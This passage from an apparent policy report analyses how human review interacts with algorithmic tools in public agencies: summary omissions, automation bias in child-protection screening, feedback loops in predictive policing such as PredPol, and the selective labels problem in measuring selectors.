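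The entry classifies the tool as "not high-impact". According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), a federal AI use is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The label is defensible if analysts read the whole tip before deciding what to do. But the department expects the tool to help the team act faster on tips recommended for urgent categories, so the recommendation can affect how long a tip waits. A report of a child in danger might wait too long if the model put it in the wrong category, and the entry gives no accuracy figures.

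AAAI-26, a major conference on artificial intelligence, used a language model differently, to add to what people read. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference gave each of 22,977 submitted papers one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, which included checking the correctness of its mathematics and the quality of its evaluations, then criticised and revised its own draft. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day for under $1 each. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer.

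In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues. Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

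The overlooked points did limited damage because people also read the papers. They would matter much more if a conference used the AI reviews to choose which papers people read. In the pilot, senior committee members could already use the AI reviews when deciding which papers advanced to a second phase, and authors could reply only if their paper advanced.

### A worked example

An agency with 10,000 files has a model summarise each one. In 5% of the summaries, a fact that should decide the case is missing. Officials open one original file in five, and when the summary of that file lacks such a fact, they notice half the time.

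| | Files |
|---|---|
| Summaries that drop a decisive fact | 500 |
| The official never opens the original | 400 |
| The official opens it but does not notice the gap | 50 |
| The official opens it and notices the gap | 50 |
| Decisions that rest on the gap | 450 |

In general, the number of affected decisions is *N* × *d* × (1 − *o* × *n*), where *N* is the number of files, *d* the share of summaries with a gap, *o* the share of originals that officials open, and *n* the share of gaps they notice in the originals they open. The formula assumes that officials are no more likely to open a file with a gap than any other, which is reasonable when the summary gives no sign that something is missing.

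The 5% is within the published range. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite omission rates for medical summaries from 3–4% in controlled tests to 47% in a study of whole hospital visits. These rates count clinically important omissions, only some of which would change a decision. Clinicians in the same study caught 50.4% of omissions without help, which gives some support to the assumption about noticing, though there were only 75 reviews. The least certain number is how often officials open the original, which an agency could find out from its computer logs.

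Noticing more gaps would not help much while officials rarely open the files. If they noticed every gap in the files they opened, 400 decisions would still involve an unnoticed gap. If they opened every file but noticed only half the gaps, 250 would.

Bedi and colleagues tested software that highlights sentences in the source that seem important and are missing from the summary. With it, the share of omissions that clinicians detected themselves rose to 60.3%, and coverage, which appears to include omissions that only the software had highlighted, rose to 79.0%. Reviews took no longer. If every file were reviewed with 79% coverage, 105 omissions would remain in the example.

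But the method works best on short documents. For radiology reports, the software had to highlight about a quarter of the sentences to find 90% of the omissions. For hospital discharge summaries drawn from many notes, with an average of 359 sentences, it had to highlight 236 for a similar result, so the clinician would reread most of the file.

A missing fact may also matter less than the example assumes. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied assistants that drop important details because they have stored a user's preference for short answers. In one test, a second model played the user and made a plan from each answer. The share of harmful plans rose from 20% to 23% in one of six conditions and did not change significantly in the other five. The simulated user often filled gaps from general knowledge. An official could do the same with common medical facts but not with what happened to one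 applicant in May.

### Time saved and what people miss

The files that officials do not open also save them the most time. In the asylum pilot, a transcript took 72 minutes without a summary. At that rate, skipping 8,000 originals would save 9,600 hours, less the time spent reading summaries. That is nearly six people's work for a year, or about 21 hours for each decision that rests on a gap. An agency could use some of this time to read the files where a mistake would do the most harm. If 3,000 of the 10,000 cases were heading for a refusal, reading those files in full would take 3,600 hours and still leave most of the saving.

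The 450 decisions should also be compared with what happens without summaries. People reading whole files would do as badly if they missed the decisive fact in 4.5% of them. They might, because the Home Office describes the mental load of reading transcripts as high, and the clinicians caught only half the omissions even though they were looking for them. In the study of answers about research papers, each model also made 51 to 62 points that the papers supported and the experts had not mentioned. Rickman notes that nobody has time to read all of a care record that covers decades, so the realistic alternative to a summary may be a quick look at the latest pages.

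Direct comparisons have found people's summaries more complete than models'. Clinicians at a Dutch hospital graded 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a doctor and one by a model, without knowing which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the model's were less complete, about equally correct and more concise. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. Other studies have found that readers prefer models' summaries and that these contain fewer invented details, but *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes some of this evidence, partly because graders may count the useful background that people often add as invention.

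These comparisons concern doctors and researchers, and none measures how much an official misses late in the day after reading several long transcripts. Tired officials could well miss more than 4.5%, in which case the agency with summaries would make fewer mistakes overall.

However, tired readers miss different things in different files, and a colleague who reads the same file may catch what the first reader missed. A model with one prompt may omit the same kind of fact every time, as Gemma did with women's illnesses, so the 450 decisions could be concentrated among people with similar cases. A second model may not help much as a check, because the four models that answered questions about research papers tended to leave out the same information.

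## What a human check can correct after selection

Human review after selection can clear people whom the software wrongly selected, but it cannot find those whom the software missed. An official can open an asylum transcript and find a fact that the summary left out, but no official can check a benefit claim that the software never sent to anyone.

The agency that checked 1,000 of its 100,000 claims had 5,000 wrong claims, and its selector sent only 300 of them to staff. Nothing staff do with the files they receive affects the other 4,700. Staff also sometimes approve a wrong claim, which adds to the misses. The share of all errors that the agency finds is the share sent to staff (6%) multiplied by the share of those that staff recognise. If staff recognised 90%, the agency would find 5.4% of its errors, and even perfect staff would find only 6%.

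When an agency defends its selector by saying that a person checks every flag, it answers only the complaint about wrong flags. The check still matters to the people flagged, as it did to the airline passengers whom reviewers ruled out, but how much it helps depends on whether reviewers look beyond the flag.

### How people use a flag

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong recommendation, such as by stopping a benefit because of a mistaken flag. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. The standard example is pilots who rely on cockpit alerts instead of looking for information themselves.

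Omission errors can also happen inside a selected file. If software highlights some payments in a bank statement, an official may check only those and miss a more important one on the same page.

Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore a system after seeing it fail, even when it is more accurate than they are. Earlier research found this mostly in predictions of future behaviour, and found over-reliance mostly in tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing an illness. Whether a claimant declared all her income also has a knowable answer, so a benefits office probably has more reason to worry about staff who agree with the system too readily than about staff who ignore it. Time pressure and complex tasks seem to increase over-reliance, while having to answer for a decision reduces it.

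People do not always defer to software more than to other advisers. In one experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias in this experiment or in a second one that also varied the teacher's ethnic background. But in the second experiment, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

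Reviewers who behave like this would correct errors unevenly. If they cleared 80 of 100 wrong flags in one group and 60 of 100 in another, the second group would still have twice as many wrong flags, even though the software had treated both groups alike. Something similar may happen in courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

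### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child protection hotlines allow a fuller test of human judgement, because staff consider every report whatever its score and can correct errors in both directions. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help call workers choose which reports to investigate. Two models estimate the chances that the authorities will place a child outside the home and that someone will report the child again. The tool converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child on the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool adds the label "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who does not want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

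For a time, a technical fault filled some of the models' inputs with zeros, so workers saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

Workers responded to the tool but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% for reports that qualified for the mandatory label on the recalculated scores. They investigated 66% of the reports that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

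The second figure is only moderately reassuring, because workers still investigated more than half of the mislabelled reports, although they rejected mistaken labels more often than labels in general. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since "mistaken" here means only that the recalculated score was below the threshold. A child whose correct placement score was 17 would lose the label but could still be in danger.

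Workers caught errors better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigations of the underscored reports led to services for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for the rest. When the displayed score was too high, workers clearly treated the misscored reports differently only in the top band. Staff who review cases after selection see only the high scores, so they have no chance to catch cases that scored too low, which is what Allegheny's workers did best.

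The workers had information that the faulty score lacked, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in the county's records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The study could not vary these conditions, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

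The Allegheny study compares workers' choices with a corrected score, a prediction that may itself be wrong. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured what happened to the children. Their randomised trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the new reports and sent investigators to roughly 30% of them. The tool showed the team a score from 1 to 20 only for families that the researchers had selected at random.

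The score estimated the probability that the authorities would move the child to foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could therefore score low, although state law required an investigation. The teams' training covered such cases, and the teams could disregard the score.

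Since the agency learns little about families it does not visit, the researchers looked for harm in statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that can point to abuse or neglect into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams had access to the score, a difference that is just statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.046). These children also had 21% fewer injury admissions, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068).

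This evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance but not the way of combining them, and none of the six reached the usual threshold alone, but other ways of combining them gave similar results. When a technical problem kept a team from seeing a score it should have had, the children did no better than those in the control group.

Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. The children they passed over later had less harm on the index than the children passed over by teams without the score. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the tool was in use, compared with 6% without it. Investigators did not normally see the score, so it is unlikely to have made them look harder.

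The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff from piecing together the family's history and left them more time for the new allegation. They cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have prompted staff to consider the history.

The abstract goes further and concludes that people with the tool would outperform the algorithm alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a simulation with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, people with the tool did better under realistic conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The simulation did show that the algorithm alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than staff without it.

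The Colorado trial supports showing a score to people who consider every case. It offers little evidence about a benefits office whose staff see only the top of a ranked list, because much of the gain came from better choices across all the reports.

### What each safeguard fixes

Agencies can design the check in several ways, and most of them help only the people whom the software has selected.

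| Safeguard | What it can fix | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons shown with the flag | Flags based on a wrong or harmless fact | Misses, and errors that the listed reasons do not mention |
| Hidden score | Deference to a high number | Misses, and the suspicion that comes with a fraud queue |
| Unflagged cases mixed in | The assumption that every file is suspect, and a few misses | Nearly all misses |
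| More time per case | Wrong decisions made in a hurry | Misses, which increase if staff check fewer cases |
| Power to overrule | Wrong flags that reviewers recognise | Misses, unless staff can also add cases |

Showing workers the tool's reasons would probably have helped in Allegheny. If the tool had shown that it counted no earlier reports about a family, a worker with the family's history open could have spotted the fault. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers might have trusted the list of reasons and stopped reading the records. They cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped users understand the system but not judge whether its output was correct. Reasons are therefore most useful when a reviewer can check them against another source.

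Hiding the score deals with the opposite danger, and the Dutch benefits office and DWP both did this. In Colorado, the teams that chose the families saw the score, but the investigators who established the facts normally did not. This seems a sensible compromise, because the score can help decide which families to investigate without biasing the evidence.

Mixing in unflagged cases, as DWP does, is the only one of these measures that shows reviewers anything the selector passed over, but it finds few errors. If the agency in the example used 100 of its 1,000 checks on unflagged claims drawn at random, it would expect to find about five of the 4,700 misses. The main benefit is that staff can no longer assume every file they review is suspect.

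With the same staff, longer checks would leave some other people's claims unchecked. Doubling the time per check would halve the number of checks to 500, and any errors in the other 500 claims would be missed. It may be better to save the extra time for difficult cases. In Colorado, almost all the benefit of the score came from complicated reports, such as those where the team's notes expressed uncertainty.

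The power to overrule the algorithm worked in both counties, although Allegheny required a supervisor's approval for some cases. Colorado's teams needed no such approval, and Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring them to investigate the highest-scoring cases would have added little benefit. Agencies elsewhere could also let staff add cases they come across themselves.

### The Dutch guidance of July 2025

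On 23 July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, which had fined the finance minister over the childcare benefits model, published guidance on meaningful human intervention in decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. The draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on scientific literature, other guidelines, court decisions and staff experience. Some respondents to the consultation argued that human intervention cannot be meaningful if the algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

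The final guidance covers most of the safeguards in the table. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises what it asks of organisations:

- reviewers who understand AI and consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs
- screens that present data in context and guard against automation bias
- suitable timing, manageable workloads and real authority to overrule
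- written policies, training and monitoring, including of how often reviewers overrule the system

The first of these has the best support from the American studies, because staff in both counties used information that the score did not include. It also exposes a weakness in many benefit checks, since a reviewer who sees only the records the model used has little basis for disagreeing with its result.

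Monitoring how often reviewers overrule the system is useful, but the figure is easy to misread. If reviewers reject 5% of flags, the selector may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving almost everything. In Allegheny, workers rejected 43% of mistaken labels and 34% of all labels, and the difference between those rates was the informative figure. An agency could look for a similar difference without waiting for a fault by giving reviewers closed cases with known outcomes and attaching false flags to some of them.

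## When selections become training data: predicted patrol areas

The result of a check often goes back into the system that chose the case. The Dutch benefits office, for example, retrained its model partly on applications the model had selected. A feedback loop occurs when a system's selections produce the data that influence its later selections. Researchers have studied feedback loops most closely in place-based predictive policing, where software chooses small areas for officers to patrol instead of people to investigate.

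### From crime reports to a patrol map

The best-known program of this kind is PredPol, which police in dozens of American cities have used. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the method behind it. The software divides a police district into boxes 150 metres square, about the size of a city block. Whenever the police record a crime of a type the program covers, its date, time, type and address go into the database. At 4 a.m. each day the software ranks the boxes by expected crime and marks the top 20 for each shift on a map, which officers receive at roll call. They patrol the boxes when they have time between calls.

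The ranking uses a formula borrowed from the study of earthquake aftershocks. The expected rate of crime in a box at time *t* is:

rate = *μ* + the sum, over all past crimes in the box, of *θω*e^(−*ω* × time since that crime)

Here *μ* is the box's long-term average, *θ* is the number of further crimes that each crime sets off on average, and *ω* determines how quickly the extra risk fades. If *θ* were 0.2 and *ω* were 0.1 per day, a burglary yesterday would add 0.018 crimes a day to the forecast, and one a month ago would add 0.001.

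The formula uses recorded crimes but not the time officers spent in each box, so ten drug arrests by officers who patrolled a box every day count as much as ten burglaries that residents reported by phone.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, call crimes that residents report "reported incidents" and those that officers find on patrol "discovered incidents". Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sends officers, because a burglary victim can call the police from any street, while a patrol can find drugs in someone's pocket only where it goes. Reports from the public have their own biases, since less than half of violent and property crimes in 2022 reached the police, according to government figures in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation by the non-profit newsroom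 The Markup.

### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues reduced the loop to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. Its colour determines which area the officer patrols.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
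3. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same colour. Otherwise leave the urn as it is.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to patrol A more. Over 100 days, the officer goes to A about 60 times and to B about 40 times. If half of all visits turn up a crime, the officer records about 30 crimes in A and 20 in B, and the ratio stays at 60:40. Each entry is accurate, unlike the unanswered letters that the IRS counted as errors, but the totals make it look as if A has more crime than B.

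Individual runs drift because a few lucky finds early on have a lasting influence. The long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls, here 60 and 40. The share averages 60%, and in about two runs in three it ends between 55% and 65%. An officer who instead chose the area by tossing a fair coin every morning would eventually learn that the areas were equal.

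When crime rates differ, the starting split of patrols stops mattering in the long run, but the result is worse. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols in B tends to 100%. Starting from an even split, 52.4% of new crimes found will be in B. This makes visits to B more likely, which raises B's share of recorded crimes again. B did have more crime, but the difference would justify sending it only 52% of the patrols.

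This limit can be too remote for any real police force to reach. By the same rule, B's share would reach 90% only after the number of crimes recorded in A had grown more than three-billion-fold. The split becomes lopsided much sooner if the crime rates differ more or the model discards old crimes, as PredPol does after a year. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions, using drug data from two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, and giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the busier neighbourhood, which should have received 57% of them.

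Reports from the public weaken the loop because they come from both neighbourhoods, wherever the officer is. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the same two neighbourhoods.

| Weight of patrol finds in the data | Long-run share of patrols in the busier neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| None | 57% (the correct share) |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% |

When the two kinds of data count equally, the error is only about three percentage points. If the crime rates are equal, giving public reports any weight will eventually correct a 60:40 start. Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports cannot remove the loop entirely, but in their model the problem is small for a department that relies mostly on calls from residents. The model assumes that residents everywhere report crimes at the same rate. If they do not, the software's predictions will reflect the difference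 in reporting.

### Discounting the expected finds

Ensign and colleagues' correction changes the third step. After the officer finds a crime, a second ball is drawn, and the new ball is added only if the second ball has the other colour.

If 90% of the balls are red, the officer goes to A on 90 days out of 100 and to B on 10. If crime rates are equal and the officer finds a crime on half of all visits, that makes 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. The second draw discards 90% of the finds in A and 10% of those in B, which leaves an average of 4.5 in each. The record now grows equally for both areas, and the split gradually returns to 50:50. A department could also keep every find and give less weight to those from likelier visits, a standard method in surveys that sample some people more often than others, but crimes reported by the public don't need this adjustment.

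An agency can apply this correction without access to the software's code, because it changes only the input data. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's published algorithm in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the correction, the predicted shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the correct one. With it, they still fluctuated a lot, but around the correct share.

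Using the correction in a real department would be harder. In the simulation, the officer visits each area with a known probability, whereas PredPol sends officers to the top 20 boxes. The box ranked 21st gets no directed patrol, and discounting the crimes found in other boxes can't recover the ones missed there. The correction also assumes that an officer finds crime at the same rate as it occurs. If officers search people more readily in one area than another, the corrected data will still make the first area look more criminal.

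### Simulated loops in Oakland and Baltimore

The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Lum explains in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) that they fed the city's police records of drug crime into PredPol's algorithm and compared the patrols it would have recommended with an independent estimate of drug use, based on public health surveys and census data. The estimate showed drug use across much of the city, but the algorithm would have sent patrols almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods, where police had already recorded most of the drug crime.

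Ensign and colleagues took figures from this work for two neighbourhoods. The one with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and the other, chosen at random, had 7, but estimated daily drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first.

Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home, where the surveys place them, and that PredPol does not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac answer that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. They chose drug crime because surveys offer a check on the police data, and most offences have no such check. They also say the loop does not depend on their estimate of drug use, because sending more officers to a place and recording what they find will make even representative data unrepresentative.

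The reply on drug crime is only partly convincing. Lum and Isaac are right that any model would have reproduced the pattern in these records. But officers mostly discover drug possession themselves, which puts it close to the bottom row of the table, whereas victims report most burglaries. The simulation shows what would happen if a department trained the algorithm on drug records, not what happened in the cities that bought PredPol. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the simulation used none of the company's actual predictions.

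*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulated policing in Baltimore, also found that feedback concentrated patrols. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hotspot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime, but in most scenarios its bias grew faster. The ranking of the methods could change with the length of the simulation, so a short pilot might favour the wrong one. If the model used all crime records, four neighbourhoods, among them Sandtown-Winchester and Canton, could wrongly appear to have higher crime rates.

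### What happened on real streets

PredPol's developers had already tested the algorithm in the field. In three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, the algorithm and a police analyst each drew up a map of 20 boxes every day, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. Over 510 days, Mohler and colleagues found that, at the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% when officers used the algorithm's maps. It fell about half as much with the analysts' maps, and that drop was not statistically significant.

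This is weaker support for the algorithm than it looks. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), two of whom had worked on the trial, concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. According to The Markup, some of the 2015 study's authors were also on the company's founding team. The trial also could not have detected a feedback loop, because the algorithm trained on crimes from both kinds of day, so any distortion caused by patrols would have affected both.

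Brantingham and colleagues examined whom officers had arrested in the trial. Inside the boxes, officers made 326 arrests on days with the algorithm's maps and 169 on days with the analysts' maps, adjusted for unequal numbers of days. The algorithm's boxes also had about twice as much reported crime, so arrests per crime were similar or lower. Total arrests across whole divisions did not rise significantly, and the ethnic make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly.

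The ethnic comparison is limited because the analysts may have favoured the same neighbourhoods as the algorithm, and because the numbers are small. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. Chance could explain the difference, but the study could not rule out a real one.

The type of crime matters more for the feedback loop. In the trial, the software predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report, so the extra arrests in the algorithm's boxes did not feed into the next map. If the software had trained on arrests, those boxes would have supplied about twice as many new records as the analysts' boxes. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say pessimism may be warranted if a department uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

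*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a working paper on an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people, comes closest to a direct observation of the feedback loop. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the data behind their PredPol maps. The software kept calculating the boxes based on the old data, but officers no longer received them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they were not.

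| Incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift | Estimated effect of being on the map | Average in PredPol boxes | Used to predict future boxes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | −2.9 | 9.3 | Mostly |
| Calls about shots fired | +0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Traffic incidents | +0.8 (weak evidence) | 1.7 | No |

Patrols that deter burglars lower the number of recorded burglaries, which lowers the box's score, so the next patrol goes elsewhere. This is the opposite of the runaway loop, and the urn model cannot produce it because its patrols never deter anyone. But calls about shots fired rose, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or residents were more willing to call with police nearby. These calls went back into the forecast, so the loop reinforced itself for shots fired. The estimated increase is larger than the average number of these calls, so its exact size is doubtful.

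Traffic incidents rose too, though the jurisdiction did not use them to make predictions. They are the kind of low-level offence that officers find when sent to an area, and the extra traffic arrests were disproportionately of Black people. Jabri had no records of where patrol cars went, so inferred their presence from the maps. The results come from one jurisdiction.

### Plainfield and the end of PredPol

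A feedback loop also requires officers to patrol the predicted areas. Plainfield, New Jersey, bought the software, but its police told The Markup that they had never used it to direct patrols. Its records show officers in only 129 of 23,760 predicted boxes during the relevant shift in 2018. Plainfield's data therefore can't be used to study feedback, but they are good for testing accuracy because patrols were unlikely to have deterred the predicted crimes.

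The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in the box during the shift. Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault in unpatrolled boxes, 32 (0.6%) were correct, and for burglary the rate was 0.1%. These rates are low partly because Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, so even if each had matched one prediction, the hit rate would have been 1.4%. A more informative measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%.

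The maps may also have had little influence elsewhere. The Markup compared predictions with arrests in 11 police departments and found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. None of the 37 other departments it asked could point to an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction.

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to its own patrol platform, ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code, but it had owned HunchLab, another predictive policing company, since 2018. Departments that switch could still create a feedback loop, depending on which crimes they feed into the software and whether officers follow the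 map. The EU's ban on predicting offenders concerns a person's risk of committing a crime, so it does not appear to cover maps that predict where crime will happen.

Some of Geolitica's customers had already stopped paying for predictions. San Ramon, California, chose the cheapest of three packages, which let police set their own patrol areas. A city can also act on a forecast without sending officers, and such a response adds no crimes found on patrol to the data for the next forecast. In Newark, New Jersey, a method called risk terrain modelling, which combines crime data with land use, showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

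## Measuring a selector when only selected cases have known outcomes

Police records have gaps where officers don't patrol, and a benefits or tax agency's records have the same gap for every case it doesn't investigate. These gaps distort the software's training and also make it hard for the agency to know how well the software works.

### The problem in symbols

Let *X* stand for the recorded features of a case, such as income or age. Let *S* be 1 if the agency selects the case for a check and 0 if it does not, and let *Y* be 1 if the case is wrong and 0 if it is correct. The agency knows *X* and *S* for the whole pool, but sees *Y* only when *S* = 1. This is the selective labels problem. The error rate in the whole pool is:

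P(*Y* = 1) = P(*S* = 1) × P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 1) + P(*S* = 0) × P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 0)

The vertical bar means "among cases where". The agency can read the first three quantities on the right from its own files; the second is the hit rate. It has no data on the last one, the error rate among cases that nobody examined.

Suppose an agency audits 2% of its cases and finds that 40% of those are wrong. The audited cases contribute 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8%, to the overall error rate. The other 98% of cases could all be correct or all be wrong, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 98.8%. The top of that range is implausible, but the reasons for doubting it come from outside the audit results. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that if nothing restricts how cases were selected, any error rate from 0 to 100% among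 the unexamined cases fits the data.

The range is 98 percentage points wide because the agency did not audit 98% of its cases. Auditing 2% of ten million cases leaves a range just as wide as auditing 2% of ten thousand.

### Why a high hit rate gives no information about misses

In the table below, the same agency has 100,000 cases, audits 2,000 and finds 800 errors. The hit rate is 40% in every row.

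| Error rate among the 98,000 unexamined cases | Errors in the whole pool | Share of all errors the agency found | Hit rate compared with a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 100% | 50 times as high |
| 1% | 1,780 | 45% | 22 times as high |
| 10% | 10,600 | 7.5% | 3.8 times as high |
| 40% | 40,000 | 2% | The same |
| 60% | 59,600 | 1.3% | 0.7 times as high |

The agency's records look the same in all five situations. In the fourth, random selection would have worked as well as the software, and in the fifth it would have worked better. A hit rate of 40% therefore cannot show that a selector beats chance, which is why DWP had to compare its advances model with a sample drawn partly from low-risk requests.

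### Why similar cases can have different error rates

An agency might try to estimate the outcomes of unexamined cases from those of similar examined cases. This works only if the examiner chose cases based solely on information in their files.

In a hypothetical office, 1,000 claims have identical records, and 100 of them are wrong. Neighbours have phoned about 100 of the claimants, and 60 of those claims are wrong. Nobody records the calls, but staff remember them and open only those 100 files. The error rate is therefore 60% among the opened claims and 4.4% (40 claims) among the other 900. An analyst who sees only the records would find no difference between the two groups. If she applied the 60% rate to all 1,000 claims, she would estimate 600 errors when there are 100.

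Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, use a rule of probability that describes this gap. Let *a* be the chance that staff examine a wrong case and *b* the chance that they examine a correct one with the same records. Then:

- odds of an error among examined cases = odds among all such cases × *a*/*b*
- odds of an error among unexamined cases = odds among all such cases × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)

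In the example, *a* is 60 out of 100 and *b* is 40 out of 900, so *a*/*b* is 13.5. The two groups have the same error rate only if *a* equals *b*. Usually *a* is larger, because examiners look for problems and often recognise them. It can be smaller, for instance if staff prefer files they can close quickly and leave the complicated ones.

Schubert and colleagues found an effect of this kind in hospital data. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. The models predicted which of these patients would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. Among the tested patients, the models had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so random guessing would give 0.5.

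The researchers then applied the models to about 43,000 patients who had not had the test. Since nobody had examined these patients' arteries, the researchers checked whether the patients had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. The models scored between 0.381 and 0.478 on this measure, so they tended to rank patients who had these outcomes below those who did not.

The researchers' explanation is similar to the phone call example. Doctors order the test for someone with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Many of the tested people with normal-looking ECGs were therefore ill, and the models learned to associate a normal-looking ECG with illness. The comparison is weakened by using different outcomes for the two groups. But models trained on kinds of heart attack, whose signs are more likely to appear on an ECG, scored 0.680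 to 0.709 on the same untested patients and the same outcome, so the outcome measure does not explain the reversal. A fraud model trained on files that staff opened after a tip could similarly learn to associate tidy records with fraud.

### From verification bias to selective labels

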